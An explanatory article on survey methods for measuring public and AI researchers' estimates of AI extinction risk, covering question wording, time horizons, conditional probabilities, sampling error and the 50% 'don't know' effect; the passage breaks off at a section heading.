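# Measuring public estimates of AI extinction risk and trust in AI developers through surveys

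## What the surveys measure and where error enters

Since the mid-2010s, pollsters and academics have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction and how much they trust the companies that build it. The answers are reported as percentages, like election poll results, but they measure something rather different from voting intention. The extinction question measures a belief about an event that has never happened. Pollsters can eventually compare a poll with the election result, but nothing comparable can check an estimate of extinction risk, and many respondents will never have put a number on it before being asked. The trust question measures an attitude towards a small set of AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a respondent may use one company's product every day without ever having heard of another.

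### Estimates, worries and mentions

An *extinction estimate* is the probability a respondent gives that AI will cause human extinction, under a stated wording and time horizon. The wording and horizon are part of the definition because 5% within ten years and 5% by 2100 are different beliefs. The informal term *p(doom)*, someone's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, is looser. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. It lists figures from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, though some of the gap may come from different meanings of "doom".

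Neither man is a *lay respondent*, a survey participant not chosen for expertise in AI or forecasting. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier surveys by audience: the general public, AI experts, and elites such as chief executives and policymakers. Lay respondents come from the first group.

Pollsters ask people about extinction in two main ways. A *concern question* asks how worried they are, on a verbal scale such as "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". A *numerical question* asks for a probability, as a percentage or as "1 in X". A person's level of concern doesn't reliably indicate the probability they would give. Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still be very concerned, because the loss would be total, and some people think it fairly likely but worry little. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US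 public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked US adults both kinds of question in June 2023. They estimated that half the population would give AI a 15% chance or more of ending humanity by 2100, and that 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all, in daily life, about AI's negative effects.

Both kinds of question suggest to the respondent that AI might end humanity. To avoid this, pollsters can measure *unprompted mentions*. They ask an open-ended question about what might cause human extinction, without naming AI, and count how many people bring it up.

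### Samples and margins

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. Most online polls use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Pollsters then correct some of the imbalance by *weighting*, or counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If graduates are 60% of the sample but 40% of the population, each graduate gets a weight of two thirds and each non-graduate a weight of one and a half.

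The *margin of error* is the range around a result that allows for the luck of the draw. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, give the standard calculation for 1,000 people drawn at random:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

That is about 3 percentage points either way. The 0.5 is the share of people giving a particular answer, set at the value that makes the margin widest. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if pollsters drew many samples the same way, about 95% of the ranges they computed would contain the true figure.

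Published margins of error can be wider than the formula for a simple random sample gives. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US advocacy group, reported a margin of 4.9 points for an online poll of 1,053 people, for which the formula gives 3.0. A margin of 4.9 points would match a random sample of 400. Weighting probably explains much of the gap, because counting one person's answer twice gives less information than counting two people's answers.

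Even the wider margin of error covers only sampling error. It doesn't include errors caused by leading questions or odd answer scales, which are the most common sources of error in polls on AI extinction.

### Five places where a survey can go wrong

Error can enter through what the pollster asks, how people have to answer, who gets an invitation, who replies, and how the analyst summarises the answers.

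People seem to report more concern about human extinction when a survey question names a cause. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nine specific causes, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. These answers seem inconsistent, because the end of humanity from any cause includes its end by nuclear war. YouGov interpreted them as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific scenario more plausible than the general case that includes it. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is stronger evidence that naming a cause raises concern than the 3-point gap for AI, which is too small to prove much.

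The answer format matters at least as much. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) includes two numerical questions from 2023 with similar time horizons. The consultancy Public First gave respondents six options for the risk of extinction from AI in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In Jamie E and Moss's poll at the think tank Rethink Priorities, respondents gave a percentage for the risk by 2100, and the median was 15%. The two polls also differed in wording, month and sample, so the gap cannot be attributed to the answer format alone. But the format can have a large effect. In an experiment on a single pool of respondents, changing how the question was asked moved the median from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

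Fixed answer options can also push estimates up. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports a 2018 survey in which US adults rated the chance of each of fifteen global risks occurring within ten years. Taken literally, and assuming the risks are independent, the average answers implied that about eight would occur, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. The researchers suggest as one possible explanation that people clustered around the middle option, 40–60%. They advise against reading the likelihoods literally.

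Surveys can also err by leaving people out. An online poll cannot reach people who are never online, about 7% of US adults in the 2021 figures that Jamie E and Moss cite. If 50% of online adults hold some view, the true national figure is between 46.5%, if no offline adults hold it, and 53.5%, if they all do. A harder problem is that people who join a paid panel may differ from their neighbours in ways that no census table records, and weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody has measured.

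People who reply to a survey may care more about its subject than those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard University, is an extreme case. Before the event, the median answer for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The organisers attribute the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to changed wording, answer bands in place of free numbers, and two years of AI progress. Milder self-selection can occur in any survey whose invitation reveals the topic, so Jamie E and Moss advertised theirs only as "A survey about current attitudes".

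The last step is summarizing the answers. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. If seven people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 90%, the median is 5%, the mean is a little over 22%, and the most common answer is 1%. Real extinction estimates are lopsided in the same way. In the June 2023 poll, the most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, so three newspapers could each have accurately reported a different figure from the same data. Jamie E and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution, which is good advice but not often followed.

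Verbal answers have the same problem. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks than benefits, and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Reporting only the last two figures would show that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one but leave out the largest group.

### Who runs the surveys, and why the sponsor matters

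Commercial pollsters such as YouGov and Ipsos publish many of these surveys. Free polls on topical subjects advertise their paid work, some of which is paywalled or never published. Universities also run polls. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Academic researchers tend to have longer-term aims. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) wanted to anticipate how electoral politics might shape AI regulation.

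Forecasting researchers want to know how and why estimates differ between groups. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and specialists in the subject differ roughly tenfold on the risk from AI. Lay estimates offer another comparison, but they also vary widely.

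Advocacy groups that sponsor polls have a legitimate interest in showing that the public agrees with them, and their evidence can be good, but this interest gives them a reason to prefer some questions to others. In the summer of 2023, three polls measured agreement with the same statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was 55% in YouGov's own poll, 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll, and 70% in the poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

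The panel company can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest figures, because the institute's poll also ran through YouGov. The gap might arise because the institute polled voters while YouGov polled adults in general, because the polls were about six weeks apart, or because the institute's questionnaire discussed the dangers of AI at length. Three polls are not enough to separate these possible causes, but they do show that the 70% figure is less firm than it would seem on its own.

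Sponsors can also influence which results get published. AI Impacts warns that several organisations on its list, including Rethink Priorities, may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. The warning is not a finding of misconduct. Rethink Priorities states that no candidate or party committee funds it, and its June 2023 report names its funder and describes its method in detail. For evidence of funding effects, Dreksler and colleagues have to rely on medicine, where researchers have linked industry funding to conclusions that favour industry.

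These errors matter more because people act on the results. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a systematic review of AI opinion research, observes that such surveys shape companies' technology policies and inform national and international policy.

### From the 2018 survey to the 2025 review

AI Impacts records a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% of American respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 71% that there should be national regulations on it. Zhang and Dafoe's survey, which began in June 2018, built on earlier large surveys by using the same wording to ask about each of 13 governance challenges, from data privacy to autonomous weapons, so that the answers could be compared. It also asked about confidence in the organisations developing AI. YouGov drew a random target sample of the adult population, then picked 2,000 members of its own panel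 to match it on key demographic traits. Zhang and Dafoe registered nearly all of their analysis in advance.

Extinction was only a small part of the survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford. Respondents judged the likely outcome of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical human at almost every economically relevant task, and 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Because of that wording, we can't tell how many of them had extinction in mind and how many just meant extremely bad. When the Centre released the results in January 2019, it described them as "more suggestive than conclusive".

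Direct questions about extinction multiplied in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. In March, Public First asked respondents for a probability. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, then ran a more careful follow-up a few days later. Rethink Priorities also ran a poll in April, modelled on YouGov's. Most of the 45 surveys on the AI Impacts list date from 2023.

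By then there were too many studies for anyone to keep track of, so the Centre for the Governance of AI published a review in January 2025. In it, Dreksler and colleagues used AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, built at Purdue University with partners at other US universities. They found weaknesses in the studies' methods. Of 112 studies with usable information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments to make the sample more representative, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

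Only 11% of the questions offer a "don't know" option. The 2018 survey offered one when it asked about the outcome of high-level machine intelligence, and 18% of respondents chose it. Without that option, these people must skip the question or invent an opinion, and readers of the results can't tell an invented opinion from a real one. Combining several questions into a single score is a standard way to average out the noise in any one answer, and 35% of surveys do this. Outsiders can seldom check an odd result, since only 17% of the publications provide their raw data.

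These percentages describe university research much better than they describe the commercial and advocacy polls that make the news, because academic publications supply 92% of the 189 public opinion surveys behind the review's statistics. The database also stops at 2023, and the review describes its survey of findings as non-systematic.

They are most troubled by the shortage of trackers, surveys that put the same question to comparable samples year after year. Germany had a monthly tracker with a thousand respondents each time between 2020 and 2024, but they knew of none for the United States. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) repeated the call for governments and research institutions to fund standardised tracking. Some questions have been repeated piecemeal anyway. For example, YouGov repeated its 2023 question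 about AI ending humanity in 2026 for *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

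## Writing the extinction-risk question

Anyone writing a survey question about extinction from AI has to choose the event, the time frame, the assumptions, and the answer format. Researchers have seldom tested these choices by varying one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from comparing polls that differ in several ways at once, and much of it dates from before 2025.

### Naming the event

Pollsters have asked whether humans will "go extinct" or "be wiped out", whether AI will "destroy humanity", and whether it will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In July 2018, a researcher tested whether "go extinct" and "be wiped out" draw different answers. Earlier surveys, some using one phrase and some the other, had produced very different estimates, so the wording was a plausible cause.

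The researcher recruited 395 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group read about humans going extinct and the other about humans being wiped out. Everyone typed in the percentage chance of this happening in the next 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three horizons in random order. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the researcher pooled them. The median estimates were 1%, 5% and 20%, respectively.

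The study rules out a large effect but not a small one. If the two groups were about equal in size, with the spread of answers that the researcher found for the 100-year question (a standard deviation of 23 points), the margin of error on the difference between their means was:

1.96 × 23 × √(1/198 + 1/198) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

The overall mean was 16%, so one phrase could have raised it by a quarter without anyone noticing. The question also covered extinction from any cause. If it named AI as the cause, "wiped out" might suggest a deliberate attack, while "go extinct" could also describe an accident or a slow decline.

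"Destroy humanity" is looser than either phrase. A respondent who expects AI to ruin human relationships or put everyone out of work might well say that it will destroy humanity, while expecting everyone to survive. In October 2025, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 US adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The wording may explain part of that gap, but so may the difference between registered voters and adults in general, or the seven months between the polls.

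Journalists often replace the event a survey asked about with a different one when they report such figures. The 53% appears in SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). YouGov had asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, but the post's title replaces destruction with extinction and likelihood with fear.

The cause named in a question is also part of the event that respondents are asked to judge. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race on Earth, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. In April 2023, 46% had said the same about AI. The gap may partly reflect the three years between the polls, but it fits the pattern in YouGov's 2023 results, where a specific cause drew more concern than the general case that includes it.

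Some researchers deliberately ask about more than extinction. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research organisation AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, explains in its *FAQ* that her team wanted to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, which suggests that extinction's share might be low.

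A respondent who puts extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment without extinction at 9% should answer 10% to a question that combines the two. If a newspaper shortens the wording to "extinction", it will report a risk ten times as high as the respondent believes. A pollster can prevent this by asking for the two probabilities separately, which requires one extra question.

### Setting the time horizon

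In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely extinction from AI was, without setting a time limit. 17% of respondents called it very likely and another 27% somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities pointed out that some of them could have been thinking of the very distant future. In its own poll of 2,444 US adults that month, it asked about the next 10 years and the next 50. It estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

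Lengthening the horizon therefore more than doubled the share. The further rise to YouGov's 44% is harder to interpret because the two organisations also offered different answer options. All these figures are shares of people, not probabilities. A report that Americans see "a 22% chance of extinction within 50 years" would be wrong, since a respondent who chose "moderately likely" might have had almost any number in mind.

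Numerical answers let an analyst check whether respondents take the horizon seriously. If the danger is the same every year, someone who gives 5% for the next 10 years should give about 23% for the next 50:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The same arithmetic turns the 2018 Mechanical Turk study's median of 1% for 50 years into 2% for 100 years and just under 10% for 500. The actual medians were 5% and 20%. Respondents may have expected the world to become more dangerous, or they may just have moved up to the next round number that felt suitable. Since everyone answered for all three horizons, they could also adjust each answer to look sensible beside the others. Asking a separate random group about each horizon prevents this and shows whether people who see only one horizon take its length into account.

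In 2023, AI Impacts put different versions of the question to separate groups of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% when the question about extinction or disempowerment had no time limit. When it ended with "within the next 100 years", the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. With samples of 1,321 and 655, the 1.8-point difference between the means is small enough to be chance. The researchers may have thought that any catastrophe would come within a century, which would make the limit irrelevant, but the figures would also fit if they had paid little attention to it.

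A pollster can also fix the probability and ask for the date. Grace and her colleagues asked both ways about the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers gave the probability of its arrival by set dates, and half gave the number of years until it would reach set probabilities. The first method put an even chance 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, a discrepancy that a poll using only one method can't reveal. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts uses both and gives them equal weight.

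If a pollster repeats a question with a fixed end date, it covers a shorter period each time. "By 2100" meant 77 years when Rethink Priorities used it in June 2023, and it means 74 now. "In the next 100 years" stays the same length but covers a slightly different period each time. These shifts hardly matter over such long periods, but a question about extinction by 2035 would cover a third less time in 2029 than in 2026, so estimates could fall only because less time was left.

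### Stating the condition

"If humanity develops very advanced AI, how likely is it to cause human extinction?" asks for a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another happens. To get the overall probability, the analyst also needs to know how likely the respondent thinks very advanced AI is. In the formula below, the vertical bar means "given":

P(extinction) = P(extinction | advanced AI) × P(advanced AI) + P(extinction | no advanced AI) × P(no advanced AI)

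Suppose a respondent answers 20% to the conditional question and thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will develop very advanced AI. If less advanced AI poses no extinction risk, the respondent's overall estimate is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. If the respondent thinks less advanced AI carries a 2% risk, that adds 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, which raises the estimate to 11%. Reporting the conditional answer of 20% as the respondent's overall estimate of extinction risk from AI would therefore roughly double the correct figure.

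The analyst has to multiply each respondent's two probabilities before averaging. If one respondent gives a 10% chance of advanced AI and an 80% risk if it arrives, while another gives 90% and 5%, their overall estimates are 8% and 4.5%, which average 6.25%. Averaging first gives a 50% chance of advanced AI and a 42.5% risk, and the product is 21.25%, more than three times too high. The error is large here because the respondent who sees more risk in advanced AI also thinks it less likely to arrive. Readers can't tell from published averages whether real respondents follow that pattern, so they can't reliably combine the averages from two separate polls.

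In a long questionnaire, it is easy to overlook what a question asks respondents to assume. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then asked how probable various long-run outcomes were, from extremely good to extremely bad. Its questions about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment did not include that assumption. Comparing the two sets of answers therefore means comparing conditional probabilities with unconditional ones.

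Conditions about policy work the same way. In March 2026, the Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* borrowed the AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The paper acknowledges that this may have pushed estimates up. A respondent might put the risk at 40% if companies go unimpeded and 10% if governments step in, and think the two equally likely. Their overall estimate would be 25%, but they should answer 40% to the Harvard question.

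If the question doesn't say whether governments intervene, some respondents will assume that they do and others that they don't, and the pollster won't know who assumed what. Stating the condition at least gives everyone the same assumption, but readers may misunderstand the result if whoever reports it leaves the condition out.

### Concern, likelihood and agreement

Concern questions are popular because they are easy to answer, but several different beliefs can produce the same answer. Rethink Priorities noted that respondents to YouGov's April 2023 question might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how terrible it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or some mixture of these.

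Rethink Priorities separated anxiety from probability by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on their own lives and on society, and asking about likelihood in a different question. It estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, in the same month that 46% expressed concern to YouGov. Many people evidently express concern when a pollster raises the subject but don't worry about it much in daily life.

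The daily-worry question covers every negative effect of AI, so it can't show how many people worry about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' analysis, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with worry than expecting extinction was. People may worry more about losing a job because they can picture it or feel they could do something about it.

*Verbal likelihood* questions, with answers such as "somewhat likely", remove the ambiguity between fear and probability, but respondents decide for themselves what each label means. In the October 2025 Yahoo News poll, 63% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61%, according to Android Central, said the same of AI improving but never surpassing human intelligence. At least 24% must have called both likely, although the two outcomes are hard to reconcile, if not strictly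 contradictory. One explanation is that respondents often use "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "I wouldn't rule it out".

Whether people think extinction is likely is also a poor guide to their priorities. In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who called extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. The two groups are hard to tell apart with figures rounded this coarsely, so believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little effect on what voters wanted politicians to deal with.

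Respondents may also adjust their answers to avoid looking foolish. Rethink Priorities tried to detect this in April 2023 by asking people to estimate the share of Americans who considered extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. Someone who is embarrassed to admit a belief may still report honestly how common they think it is. The median guess was 13% and the mean 18%, while 9% of respondents said they held the view themselves. The gap could mean that some people concealed their fears, but it could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what others think, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

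*Agreement questions* present a statement and ask whether the respondent accepts it. They suit campaigns that want to know whether the public backs a particular statement, and they let pollsters use the same words in different countries and years. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities tested whether asking people if they "agree" with such a statement produces different results from asking if they "support" it. It showed 2,407 US adults the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Everyone answered in both formats. Rethink Priorities balanced the order of the formats across respondents and randomised the direction of the answer scale.

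| Format | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

The choice made almost no difference to the headline figure, but some people who disagreed with the statement chose the neutral option when the alternative was to oppose it. Because the same people answered both questions, one after the other, they may have given similar answers to be consistent. The test also can't detect *acquiescence*, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, since that would raise both figures. To measure it, a pollster would have to show a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as that extinction from AI should not be a global priority, and check whether the share who disagree with it matches the share who agree with the original.

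Whatever the question format, agreement with the statement doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks extinction is. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed with the statement but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower figure. Rethink Priorities adds that people who agree with the statement may not support particular policies, and that people who reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may still support some.

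The text around a statement may matter more than the verb. In spring 2023, YouGov used several wordings to ask about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. One wording mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it. Support ranged from 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, briefly explained why others disagreed, and estimated support at 51%. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure.

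That is plausible, but two other results make it less certain. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and support was still 60%. And when Rethink Priorities repeated, almost word for word, a January 2023 Monmouth University question about a federal agency to regulate AI, it found 70% in favour, compared with Monmouth's 55%. If two polls can differ by 15 points on nearly the same question, a gap of 7 to 10 points between two different questions doesn't prove that the wording caused it.

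Asking for a numerical probability avoids vague labels, and only numerical answers allow calculations across time horizons and conditions. However, Rethink Priorities warns that people who give a probability may not understand what it implies.

### Asking without naming AI

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults online, using an open question to count unprompted mentions of AI. Respondents filled in three spaces with the things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years.

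In this survey, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, sorted thousands of free-text answers into categories such as climate change, pandemics and AI, and checked each assignment in a separate step. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. They counted mentions of robots as AI but put general complaints about technology in a separate category. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has asked the public a similar question since December 2022, counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". These choices affect the result, particularly when few people mention AI.

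After weighting, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI as a cause of human extinction. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. YouGov had asked the British public in 2023 to choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI. The main risks ranked in a similar order in both surveys, except that nuclear war ranked above climate change in YouGov's.

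The list made more difference than the drop from 17% to 9% suggests. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each, so most risks should have scored higher in the open survey. Climate change did, rising from 38% to 58%. AI made up roughly one in twelve of the choices from YouGov's list but only about one in thirty-three of the open answers. Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it listed reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

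An unprompted mention shows that a risk came to mind, but not how likely the person thinks it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000 may name it, while someone who puts it at 10% may leave it out because three other risks worry them more. The limit of three answers can also produce odd differences between groups. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI more than other voters did, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which left many of them with room for another answer.

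When respondents can pick only one item from a list of possible causes of extinction, the results don't show how likely they think the others are. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll of US adults, just 4% chose AI as the single most likely cause, against 42% for nuclear war. Half the population could have ranked AI second, and the poll would not have shown it. The question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows up to three choices but sets no time limit, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of a question about the next 100 years.

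A pollster can collect both unprompted mentions and estimates by asking the open question first, because anything respondents write after reading a question about AI and extinction is no longer unprompted.

### Do these questions create the fear they measure?

Critics have pressed this objection hardest against AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, who ought to be harder to lead than lay respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought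 almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking experts for a probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and uncertain their views are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In their own survey in the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use, at 11%.

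That figure is weaker evidence against AI Impacts than it appears. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk, and one of the answers under "safety" was about artificial general intelligence arriving before people were ready for it. Adding all four categories to existential risk would bring the total to at most 12%, which is still a minority.

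AI Impacts' main reply is that it tests for wording effects and reports them. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Nearly all respondents had earlier divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Grace also told Scientific American that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, though not to the exclusion of other topics.

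| What the probability referred to | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |

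The median is 5% or 10% in every version of the question, which supports AI Impacts, since a fluke of one wording would not produce that pattern. But random assignment can only show the effects of things that differ between versions. Every version mentions extinction, so if the mention itself raises estimates, it raises them in all versions and comparing them won't show the effect.

The means give the critics some support. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome should, if anything, have drawn higher estimates, because it covered more than extinction or disempowerment and assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. In 2023 its mean was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the questions that asked only about catastrophe. The balanced question made respondents assign some of the 100% to good outcomes, which probably reminded them that good outcomes were possible. Question order may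 also have affected the results, because people answered the balanced question first and the extinction question at the end. A cleaner test would give each question to a separate random half of the sample, and pollsters could run it just as easily with the general public.

The balanced question also addresses part of O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint. In 2023, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which shows a good deal of uncertainty.

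The second row of the table is the oddest result. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. When this discrepancy first appeared, Grace (2022) suggested in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that it might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People favour round numbers, so a handful of respondents can move the median from one to the other.

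That was a reasonable guess with only 149 and 162 respondents, but the anomaly recurred in 2023 with 1,321 and 661. The means that year differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between samples of that size). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A better explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which YouGov had suspected in its polls of the public. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how the disaster could happen, which makes it easier to imagine. Van Erven wanted the survey to specify a mechanism. That would make the question clearer, but this result suggests that it could also raise the estimates.

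Careless reporting then mixes up the versions of the question. In early 2024, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But the version that mentioned loss of control had a median answer of 10%, and all three versions asked about disempowerment as well as extinction.

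## Asking for a probability

People can give useful probabilities for some events. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* that respondents to the US Health and Retirement Study report chances of survival that are, on average, very close to those in life tables. But most people know a good deal about their own health, and the chance of living another ten years is rarely tiny. Extinction from AI is unfamiliar and may be very unlikely, and people get little practice in daily life at telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000.

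If respondents can answer only in whole percentages, someone who puts the risk at 1 in 5,000 must either report no risk or overstate it fiftyfold. A text box usually accepts decimals, but people hardly ever type them. Only two of about 1,800 Dutch adults did so when Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked them for the chance that the next day would be very cloudy.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Answers to probability questions cluster at 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100%. Most of this rounding does little harm, such as when someone answers 10% but would have said 9% or 12% after more thought. The cluster at 50% is a bigger problem, because many people who choose it don't seem to be giving a probability.

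In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) looked at surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found suspiciously many answers of 50%. They concluded that some people write "50%" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. The excess disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of producing their own number.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, checked this reading by asking people what they had meant. The 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Answers from people who said they didn't know also correlated more weakly with age, illness and visits to specialists, so those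 answers contained less information about the risk.

A few people who answer 50% out of ignorance can badly distort a survey's mean estimate of extinction risk. If 90 respondents think the risk is 1% and 10 have no idea and write 50%, the mean is 5.9%, and five of those percentage points come from the people with no view. Some people do think extinction is as likely as not, so deleting every 50% answer would be wrong. A pollster can instead ask anyone who answers 50% whether it is an estimate or a way of saying "I don't know", then publish the results with and without those who meant "I don't know".

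It also helps to explain the scale in advance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely to happen or not, and that 0% means it certainly won't. This should discourage people from carelessly answering 50%, but it doesn't show them how far apart 1% and 0.001% are.

### What the scale suggests

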